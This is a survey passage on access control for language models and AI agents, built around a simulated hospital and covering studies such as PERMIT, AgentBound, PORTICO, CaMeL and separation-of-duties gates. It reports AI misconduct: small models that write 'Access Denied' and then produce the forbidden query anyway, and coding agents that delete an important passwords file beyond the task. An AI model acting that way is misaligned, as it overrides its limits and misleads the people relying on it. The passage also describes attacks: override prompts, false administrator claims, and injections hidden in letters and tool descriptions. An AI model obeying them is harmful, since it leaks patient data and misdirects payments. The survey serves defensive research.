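In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompt rules that restrict answers by role, using about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital system with medical, financial, logistics and personnel staff. Each role had four permission levels that determined which data fields a user could learn. The restricted fields were already in the context, so only the model's behavior kept them from the user. Without the rules, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B disclosed restricted information in about 97% of tests. With them, Llama did so in 9.0% of tests and Qwen in 42.2%. A hospital that relies on prompt rules would therefore have to retest them whenever it changes models. When prompts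 told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator, Llama's rate rose to 14.0%.

Adding only a label to the prompt is even less effective. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on several groups of data, with a short prefix such as "use domain 1" before each example. The models then answered about equally well with the right prefix and the wrong one. The prefixes differed by only a token or two, so more distinctive wording might work better.

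### A separate check

A second program can check the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user receives it. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training a model to answer or refuse by itself. The study simulated organisations with 20 roles and used 6,000 training examples per data set. One set reused general instructions, grouped by topic, and the other contained invented office requests.

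On the reused instructions, the best small text classifier, ModernBERT Large, wrongly granted 18.9% of forbidden requests and wrongly refused 4.7% of permitted ones. Llama 3.2 3B, trained to answer or refuse directly, wrongly granted 26.7% and wrongly refused 16.7%. Separating the access decision from the answer reduced both kinds of error.

These rates of wrongly granted access match the results for only one kind of forbidden request, in which a user with a real role asks for something above that role's level. They appear to exclude tests with garbled role names, such as "one.two" for "1.2", where ModernBERT Large granted access about half the time. That weakness matters less if the login system supplies the role in a fixed format, but users can still write a false role into their question. A Llama classifier resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on similar examples.

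In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura and colleagues tested whether models follow permissions for tables and columns. The models had to answer a question in ordinary English by writing a database query in SQL, or refuse if the user's role didn't cover the data. A rule could, for instance, let a user see employees' names but not their salaries. The researchers added four roles to each database in two existing collections, Spider and the more complex BIRD.

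When GPT-4o-mini decided whether to allow a request and wrote the query in one step, it let through 29% of the forbidden requests in Spider. When one copy wrote the query and another checked it against the policy, they let through 14%. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which is a smaller model, let through 7%. On BIRD, which it had not trained on, it let through 19%, and 44% of its refusals were wrong.

In the two-step system, the share of refusals that were wrong also rose with policy length, from 14% with policies of about 2,700 characters to 47% with policies of about 22,700. The effect on leaks is unclear, because the paper reports a leak rate of 33% for long policies but also a recall that implies a rate below 3%. Small models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway, so software that only checks for a refusal at the start of an answer would miss the leak.

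### Adapters that only some users can load

An *adapter* is a small set of weights that works alongside a model's original ones. In the common type, LoRA, fine-tuning leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer then computes

output = W·x + B·(A·x)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If A has 64 rows and B has 64 columns, the adapter contains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. The serving software can add or remove an adapter without changing the model.

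The hospital could train one adapter on psychiatric letters and another on surgical letters. When a surgeon logs in, the software loads only the surgical adapter. However she words her question, she cannot extract a psychiatric diagnosis that exists only in the other adapter, because the model isn't using those weights. A model that relies on refusing such questions still has the diagnosis in its active weights, and a clever prompt may extract it.

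Jayaraman's team defines this idea formally. A *security domain* is a set of records that all require the same credentials. When a user u has access to the domains Sᵤ, the system may compute an answer using only the weights trained on Sᵤ and weights that belong to no restricted domain. Access control is correct if this holds for every answer to every user.

Adapters satisfy the definition because no forbidden record has influenced the weights in use. Each domain's records change only the adapters assigned to it, and the software loads only adapters whose domains the user may access. The trusted computing base therefore includes the login system, the table that links users to adapters, and the sorting of the training data. If somebody puts a psychiatric letter among the surgical ones, the system still satisfies the definition, but the surgeon may learn the letter's contents. The definition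 also doesn't cover facts that the original model learned before fine-tuning.

Many users may access several domains, and Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways to serve them:

- *Activate* loads all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs. They interfere with one another, and performance collapses beyond two domains.
- *Merge* combines trained adapters into a new one in advance. This tolerates more domains, but answers still get worse as their number grows.
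- *Union* trains a new adapter on the combined data of each set of domains. It gives the best answers but takes the most training.

To test a finished system, an auditor logs in as different users and compares the results. The difference in results between permitted and unpermitted users is the *access advantage*, which the paper measures in two ways. The *Domain Distinguishability Index* (DDI) measures how well the auditor can tell which data trained the active adapter. Models usually predict text from their own training data better than other text. In its main version, the DDI is the probability that a training text scores as more familiar than a text from another domain, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The *Utility Gap Index* (UGI) is the drop in answer quality when the system loads the wrong adapter for a question.

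These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The DDI comes from one of five detection methods, with one domain per user. The UGI is the gap in the share of answers that match the reference word for word, with two domains per user:

| Data | Domains | Training records | DDI | UGI, Activate | UGI, Merge | UGI, Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple-choice questions about weapons | 3 | 2,936 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
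| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3 | 360 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 4,089 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1, news articles | 4 | 45,622 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| PubMedQA, medical articles | 10 | 200,000 | 0.90 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

For PubMedQA, other measures of answer quality showed almost no gap. The team had created PubMedQA's ten domains by grouping similar articles, so an adapter trained on one group was nearly as useful for another. DDI values averaged close to 0.5 with the prompt prefixes.

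Jayaraman's team considers a gap above 0.2 in exact answers sufficient evidence that access control works. By that standard, Activate and Merge fail on GPQA and RCV1, although both load only permitted weights. Their gaps are small mainly because interference worsens the answers permitted users get. The UGI, which measures this gap, therefore reflects both security and answer quality, so the DDI is a better test of whether the software loads the right adapter. Even a perfect DDI doesn't prove that nothing leaks, because the score depends on the quality of the auditor's detection method.

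Dividing the data can also make the model less useful. On new SimpleQA questions, the separate adapters gave exact answers 2% of the time, compared with 17% for one adapter trained on everything. Each separate adapter had learned from only a fraction of an already small data set. On the much larger RCV1, the two approaches performed about equally well.

### Changing the model's activations

While a model processes text, it passes a list of numbers, called *activations*, from layer to layer for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584. Sun and colleagues compared the activations for the same medical question with and without a permission rule in the prompt. The differences followed a pattern, and in Qwen2.5-7B just 13 directions accounted for 80% of their variation.

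PERMIT, the method they built on this finding, measures the activations h along a few such directions, adjusts the measurements for the user's permission level, and writes part of the change back:

z = R·h

z′ = W·z + b

new h = h + α·Rᵀ·(z′ − z)

R contains the directions, and Rᵀ converts the change back into ordinary activations. W and b are specific to a permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. The system learns R, W and b from examples of permitted answers, without changing the model's own weights. For example, if there is only one direction, the measurement is 2, and W and b for clerks would change it to 0, then an α of 0.5 moves it halfway, to 1. In tests, an α of about 0.5 gave the best balance, because weaker changes allowed more leaks and stronger ones also suppressed permitted information.

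With this version of PERMIT, Llama leaked restricted information in 0.0% of tests and Qwen in 2.5%. Under attack prompts, Llama leaked in 1.0% of tests. With a second version, which can only weaken each measurement or leave it unchanged, Qwen leaked in 11.0% of tests.

The paper's headline claim is an 18-point improvement in answer quality over ControlNet, an earlier method that also changes activations. Compared with rules in the prompt, PERMIT had fewer leaks on Llama and practically the same answer quality (0.828 versus 0.832 on a scale up to 1). On Qwen, it improved both.

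A measured leak rate of 0.0% doesn't rule out leaks, because a system that leaks nothing in 3,000 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 0.1%. An attacker may also find prompts unlike those in the tests. Sun's team claims no formal guarantee and recommends using the method alongside existing access control. The hospital can also remove a forbidden field, such as an ID number, before building the prompt. Changing activations is more useful for free text, where permitted and forbidden facts may share a sentence.

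### Leaks and needless refusals

A system that refuses everything never leaks, so each leak rate should come with the share of permitted questions that were blocked. Lorenzo and colleagues report precision and recall for *ARBITER*, the model-based filter for questions about game spells, and both error rates can be calculated from these. With its best model, *ARBITER* let through about 9% of forbidden questions and blocked about 28% of permitted ones. The fixed filter it was compared with let through 2% and blocked 25%, partly because of failed searches.

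| Method | Forbidden requests let through | Permitted answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Almheiri and colleagues, separate classifier | 19% | 5% |
| Almheiri and colleagues, one model answers or refuses | 27% | 17% |
| Klisura and colleagues, one step, Spider | 29% | 9% of refusals were wrong |
| Klisura and colleagues, query and check, Spider | 14% | 11% of refusals were wrong |
| Klisura and colleagues, fine-tuned Mistral, Spider | 7% | 6% of refusals were wrong |
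| Lorenzo and colleagues, model-based checks | 9% | 28% |
| Lorenzo and colleagues, fixed filter | 2% | 25% |
| Sun and colleagues, rules in the prompt, Llama | 9% | 23% of permitted details missing |
| Sun and colleagues, PERMIT, Llama | 0% | 19% of permitted details missing |

In the last two rows, the model also missed 19% of permitted details when it had no rules, so PERMIT did not increase the share it missed. Results can be compared only within a study, because the tasks differ between studies. The models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, though none of these studies measured how many fewer.

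### Can a model be access control?

Jayaraman's team argues that a system either achieves access control or doesn't, and that probabilistic solutions are therefore unsatisfactory. Many security engineers similarly say that language models can't provide access control because it must be deterministic and they aren't.

Someone can work out in advance what a fixed rule will do with every request. Nobody can do this for a model, because a harmless change in wording may change its decision. Making the model deterministic doesn't remove this problem. The fine-tuned Mistral always chose its most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same result, yet it was wrong about 7% of the forbidden requests.

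This difference matters most when a user can try again. If each attempt to get past a check has a 9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a clerk can learn from each refusal. Repeating a question doesn't help her get past a filter that compares her role with a label.

Text-to-SQL is the clearest case for a fixed rule. The researchers used an ordinary program to work out which requests were forbidden, and databases already enforce permissions for tables and columns. If the hospital runs each query under the user's own database account, the database will reject a query for a forbidden column, whatever the model wrote.

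The opposing argument is that labels can't express rules that depend on meaning. Lorenzo's team adds that labels are laborious to update, whereas an administrator can change a role in ARBITER by editing the role's description.

The hospital has rules of both kinds. A label can enforce "Clerks may not read psychiatric notes", and replacing it with a model's judgement would only add errors. "Clerks may read appointment letters but may not learn diagnoses" is harder to enforce. One letter asks the patient to bring her insulin pen, which reveals that she has diabetes. A label that allows appointment letters lets this one through, while a label that blocks them all stops the clerks from working. If a model-based check missed 9% of these cases, 1,000 revealing letters would lead to 90 disclosures instead of 1,000, but the hospital still couldn't promise that clerks never learn a diagnosis. To promise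 that, it would have to give clerks only fields such as the date and place.

A model can therefore narrow access safely but shouldn't widen it. The fixed filter runs first, and the model-based check may only remove more. If the errors in the *ARBITER* test were independent, the two filters together would let through 0.02 × 0.09, or about 0.2%, of forbidden questions and block 1 − 0.75 × 0.72, or 46%, of permitted ones. The true share of permitted questions blocked would probably be lower, because the same failed searches affect both filters, but it would be at least 28%. The hospital should reserve the second check for documents whose labels are known to be too coarse.

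Adapters fit the argument for fixed rules because an ordinary program, rather than the model, makes the access decision. The program selects the weights, just as a document filter selects the notes.

### Time, training and storage

Sun's team found that Llama took 2.25 seconds to answer without any rules, 2.32 with rules in the prompt and 2.33 with PERMIT. Qwen took 2.13, 2.29 and 2.43 seconds. PERMIT added 0.0018% to Llama's weights, which is about 144,000 numbers, or 0.3 MB at two bytes each.

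Separate checks are likely to take more time. Klisura's two-step system runs a model twice, and *ARBITER* puts a question through an input check, a search, the answering model, a fact check and an output check. Lorenzo's team didn't measure the delay and warns that it could be too long for live use.

*Permissioned LLMs* trained its adapters for five passes through the training data on eight H100 GPUs. Each pass took a few minutes for the smallest data set and a couple of hours for RCV1, so training on RCV1 used roughly 80 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't give the adapters' size. If matrices of the same rank were added to every large matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter would have about 170 million parameters and take up 340 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model.

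That is little storage for a few departments, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten wards form 45 pairs, and training a Union adapter for every pair would use each ward's letters nine times. Adapters for all 1,023 possible combinations would take up almost 350 GB. A hospital needs adapters only for the combinations of access its staff have, and could reduce the number further by training on a few broad domains.

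Some changes are also slow. If the hospital withdraws a whole domain from a user, the software stops loading that domain's adapter for them, but if it restricts one letter, it has to retrain every adapter that learned from it. Almheiri's models have a similar problem, since the researchers provided no way to add or change roles after training.

### Tiers for verified users

Model providers also vary what a model will do according to who is asking. They usually restrict a skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, rather than access to a customer's data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a model whose public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI plans to expand access and offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards.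 In its *System Card* (June 2026) for the preceding versions, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Such a tier combines a fixed rule with a probabilistic one. The account's status determines which safeguards apply, and ordinary software can enforce this reliably. But the safeguards have to recognise dangerous requests, so like any classifier, they can block harmless requests or allow dangerous ones. The model's weights contain the skill in both tiers, whereas a skill stored in a domain adapter is absent if the software doesn't load the adapter.

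A provider has to verify who the user is and whether the user's work justifies the access. An identity document can establish the first. For the second, the provider might rely on an employer's confirmation, a contract or a record of published research. None of these shows what the user will do next, so the provider still has reason to monitor verified accounts.

One objection is that this favours large organisations. A hospital group with a security department can supply contracts and references, but a small clinic or an independent researcher may have neither, even though they also need to find weaknesses before attackers do. A provider can reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria, accepting several kinds of evidence and letting applicants appeal.

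Account theft is harder to solve, because a verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. If the hospital's security officer has access to the less restricted tier, anyone who steals her password and gets past any further login checks has it too. The provider can require a hardware key at login and allow access only from certain machines. The hospital can use a separate account for this work so that the officer's everyday account doesn't have the extra rights.

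## Permissions for agents that act on a user's behalf

When Dr Weber asks an agent to send a discharge note, the notes and mail servers receive requests from a program and have to decide whose permissions apply. *Delegation* means that one party lets another act for it, usually within limits. An agent needs delegated rights to be useful, but it also reads text from strangers and can't reliably tell instructions from data.

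### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the central danger, which is that a program may use its own permissions to do something its user isn't allowed to do. A company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler destroyed the records.

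A *confused deputy* is a program with broad rights that is tricked into using them for someone with fewer rights. Agents are especially vulnerable because anyone whose text reaches an agent's context can try to trick it.

Many organisations run an agent under a *service account*, a single account that belongs to the program. Suppose the hospital creates an account called `assistant` and lets it read every note, since some doctor will need each of them. When a clerk asks about a diagnosis, the notes server checks whether `assistant` may read the note, then returns the text. In effect, every user and any stranger who hides an instruction in a referral letter has all the rights of `assistant`. The hospital also can't tell from the server's log who asked, because the log records only `assistant`. The harness could check the clerk's role before each request, but a single forgotten check would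 expose every note.

### What the user, the agent and the task have in common

A safer rule allows an action only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the current task needs it:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Dr Weber's task is to send patient 4711's discharge note to Dr Martin:

| Permission | Dr Weber | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
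| `notes.read`, patient 4711 | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| `notes.read`, her other patients | yes | yes | no | refused |
| `mail.send`, Dr Martin's registered address | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| `mail.send`, any other address | yes | yes | no | refused |
| `prescriptions.create` | yes | no | no | refused |
| `index.update`, the search index | no | yes | no | refused |

If a clerk starts the same task, the result in the first row changes to a refusal, because the clerk is not allowed to read the note. An injected instruction to mail the note elsewhere also fails, even though Dr Weber and her agent are both allowed to write to other addresses.

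The task's permissions are the hardest to determine. If the model proposes them after reading the letter, a prompt injection in the letter can influence the proposal. The hospital can instead write a template for each common task and have Dr Weber choose the patient and recipient from a list before the agent reads anything, although she can still choose the wrong recipient if the list contains more than one Dr Martin.

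### From sign-in to tool call

A *token* is a signed piece of data that carries limited rights. In a typical design, it connects the user to the tool as follows:

1. Dr Weber signs in to the hospital's login service.
2. The agent asks that service for a token. The token names Dr Weber, the agent, the permitted actions and the one server that may accept it, and it expires after perhaps five minutes.
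3. The agent sends the token with its request to the notes server.
4. The notes server checks the signature, the expiry time, its own name and the requested action. It then checks whether Dr Weber may still read this patient's notes.

The last check matters because her permissions may have changed since the login service issued the token. A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires, and only for the listed actions.

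Most systems that let agents act on a user's behalf build on *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without giving it her password. Rashidi describes a proposal to extend OAuth with credentials that identify the agent as well as the user. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. The paper considers how existing standards could apply to such agents but sets no requirements.

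When one agent passes part of a job to another, the second agent's token should carry no more rights than the first's and should name everyone in the delegation chain. Rashidi's review includes a formal result showing that one agent with an unverifiable identity undermines the verification of every agent after it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has used OAuth for remote tool servers since 2025. Under its June 2025 revision, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for a different service. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service, which could otherwise treat the tool server as the user. But authorisation is optional in the protocol, and tool servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from that computer's settings. These local servers also run with the user's rights on the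 machine, which tokens do not restrict.

### Permissions for tool servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) limits those rights with an idea borrowed from Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs. Each tool server comes with a *manifest*, a list of general capabilities such as reading files or accessing the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific directories and web addresses for those capabilities. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else.

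A language model can draft the manifest from the server's source code. The team drafted manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. The reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to mean that developers accepted 17 of the 21 manifests on which they reached a verdict. Four more were still under discussion, and 71 got no reply. In a separate check by two of the researchers, 28 of 48 manifests matched their handwritten versions exactly. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would stop a server from working but would not give it extra access.

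AgentBound blocked a map server that secretly sent its requests to an attacker's address. It didn't stop an attack in which a clock server's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the attack changed only the recipient and the payment tool still contacted only its permitted service. The container added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to server startup and an average of less than a millisecond to each operation.

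### Rights that end with a subtask

A permission that an agent needs now may be unnecessary an hour later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which withdraws an agent's temporary rights as soon as their purpose ends.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry it over into another, `src/serialization.py`. A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start and what it may request later. At first the agent can reach only the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues a *handle*, a reference that works only for that file and only during this subtask. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, and any later call that uses it fails before reaching the file. The model can't extend its access by claiming that the subtask is still open,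 because PORTICO decides that only from trusted events, such as a test run it started itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. After the subtask ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file, and the other version allowed all ten. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often real agents misuse old rights.

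Agents completed less work under the stricter limits. On tasks that often needed extra files, agents under PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. Without any way to request more access, they finished only 21%. In tests on real software projects, agents finished 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 when access stayed open. Some contracts ended access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

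Text that the agent has already read stays in its context after the handle expires, so the agent can still repeat that text in a letter. The same is true after a document permission is revoked.

### Several agents and one policy

The confused deputy problem can also arise between agents. A scheduling agent that isn't allowed to read notes could ask the records agent for a diagnosis, supposedly to choose the right clinic. The records agent is allowed to read the diagnosis and might simply answer.

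SEAgent addresses this with mandatory rules, which users and agents can't change, and with rules based on attributes. According to Rashidi, SEAgent records the exchanges between agents and tools in a graph of information flows. A rule can then depend on who started a request as well as which agent made the final call.

The *Open Agent Passport* runs a fixed policy check before every tool call. Rashidi reports that the attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming that nobody had compromised the enforcement software. Rashidi does not report how many legitimate calls the policy blocked.

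| System | What it limits | When rights change | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | a tool server's access to the machine | when the user approves access at start-up | misuse of a permitted service |
| PORTICO | an agent's actions on particular files and services | when a subtask begins or ends | errors in the contract, text already in the context |
| SEAgent | requests between agents and tools | when attributes or recorded flows change | exchanges that no rule forbids |
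| Open Agent Passport | each tool call | when the deployer edits the policy | permitted calls that nobody wanted |

The systems work at different points, so a deployer could combine them. Rashidi found no study that tested access-control systems and sandboxes against the same attacks, which makes it hard to say how much protection each would add.

### Separating proposal, approval and execution

Separation of duties, which for example keeps one person from both ordering and approving opioids, can also apply to an agent. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design in which a planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. The planner may submit a typed record with an operation and a full file path, so the gate does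 not have to interpret a shell command.

Jing ran a benchmark of 313 cases. The main attack figures come from 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden command:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% of 117 | benchmark decisions |
| Gate with fixed rules | 43.6% of 117 | benchmark decisions |
| All four roles | 30.8% of 117 | benchmark decisions |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% of 117 | benchmark decisions with a modelled sandbox |
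| The real sandbox | 7.6% of 66 | measured by running the attacks |

The last two rates agree mostly by coincidence. For the same 66 attacks, the model of the sandbox predicted a rate of 3.0%. Across all 94 attacks that Jing reran, the model predicted five successes and five occurred, but they were different ones. One of the attacks that actually succeeded deleted a file outside the agent's workspace. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace, but blocked deletion only on the same disk as the workspace.

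Much of the protection came from the ordinary sandbox. Jing ran 88 of the attacks with and without the real sandbox, and 45 of them were refused with it but went through without it. The full system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1%. The figure was 20.4% before correcting for five read-only commands that Jing found the model had treated as writes.

### Tracking where data came from

Permission checks usually cover an action but not where its details came from. *Information-flow tracking* labels data and keeps the labels attached as programs combine and copy it.

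CaMeL, which Jing discusses as a related design, splits the work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The second reads untrusted text and returns values from it, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of every value and checks a policy before each tool call.

If Dr Weber asks the agent to send a note to the address in a referral letter, the letter can supply a false address, but it can't add an upload to the program. The interpreter also records that the address came from the letter, so a policy that accepts only addresses from the hospital's directory would block the note.

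Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that it completed 77% of the tasks in a common test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL typically used almost three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. It also handles open-ended requests such as "do whatever this letter asks" poorly, because the first model has to write the program without reading the letter.

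Microsoft's FIDES keeps a single planning model and labels data by who may read it and whether its source is trustworthy. A result that combines several sources takes their strictest labels. Therefore, if the planner reads an untrusted letter, every later action counts as untrusted, and the policy may block the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES can keep the letter in a variable that the planner passes along without reading. A separate model can then answer a narrow question about the letter, such as whether it mentions an allergy. This takes extra model calls, and even a yes-or-no answer can be wrong.

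### When a file changes after the check

Dr Weber approves an email with `discharge.pdf` attached. Before the agent sends it, another program replaces the file with a different patient's note. The path is the same, so a system that ties approval to the path sends the wrong document.

In Jing's first version, two of seven attacks of this type deleted a test file that the system should have protected. The new version stores a hash of the approved file, and the executor computes the hash again just before it acts. After this change, none of the seven attacks ran. Each approval also works only once, so an attacker can't use it for a second action.

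Many things an agent relies on have no fixed bytes to compare, such as a web page that can change between the agent's plan and its click, or an appointment that a colleague can edit. Rashidi cites a study in which rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls only reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8%. It is more reliable to have the server compare and act in one step, for example by cancelling an appointment only if it is still at 9:00.

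### Allowed actions that nobody asked for

An agent can also cause damage without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless requests and recorded actions outside the scope of the task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some important passwords. Several agents deleted all three files.

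This study is the original source of the 17.1% that Rashidi cites as an upper limit. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6 on 76 scenarios, overstepped in 13 when the prompt had no statement of scope and in none when it had one. On the larger set of 500 scenarios, Claude Code reached 27.7% with the model Sonnet 4.6, so 17.1% isn't the maximum.

OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, overstepped in only 1.1% of runs with the same Sonnet model. Across all three shared models, its rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks and Claude Code about 70%, so asking didn't lower task completion in these tests. The researchers had switched off the other agents' permission prompts, so those agents may overstep less in ordinary use. The automatic scoring also raised some false alarms, as human reviewers confirmed only about three-quarters of the cases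 it had flagged in a sample of 50 runs.

A statement of scope is easy to add, but it probably won't eliminate the hospital's problem. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, the statement's effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The task's permissions can stop an overeager action if they are narrow enough. Allowing the agent to delete only `scratch.tmp` protects the passwords, but allowing it to clean up the folder doesn't, because the agent still has to judge which files are junk. For vague requests, it is safer for the agent to move files to a holding folder and delete them only after Dr Weber has looked at the list.

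### When the policy is wrong

PORTICO enforces a contract even when the contract is mistaken, and one that grants too many permissions causes no noticeable failure.

Taking the overlap of three sets of permissions limits the damage from a mistake in one of them, as long as different people maintain them. If an administrator accidentally lets the agent read every ward's notes, the agent still can't show a clerk anything that the clerk may not read. The overlap doesn't help if all three sets draw on the same faulty staff list.

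Stricter behaviour can also hide a mistake. In Jing's system, a programming error made the gate refuse every request of two types, which looked like good security in the overall figures. Another mismatch, in which the gate permitted some folders that the sandbox didn't, caused the refusals of harmless tasks. A hospital should therefore test each policy with actions that must succeed as well as actions that must fail.

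### Users who approve everything

If Dr Weber approves every request, the rule "ask first" has the same effect as "allow". Jing's main results, including the 7.7%, count every approval request as granted, so they estimate how the system performs when the person approving requests stops no attacks.

Under the same assumption, instructions to the model gave almost no protection. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action, and 94.7% of the disguised attacks still succeeded. One model, GPT-6 Astra, never refused anything and asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions, so every attack got through when the user was inattentive.

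An approval should therefore never give the agent more permissions than the user has. The hospital should also forbid some actions outright, such as deleting the audit log. For a few dangerous actions, it can require a second person's approval. For example, a pharmacist could confirm an opioid order that Dr Weber's agent has prepared. The second person must not be able to hand the decision to another agent, because two agents that approve each other's requests provide no separation of duties.
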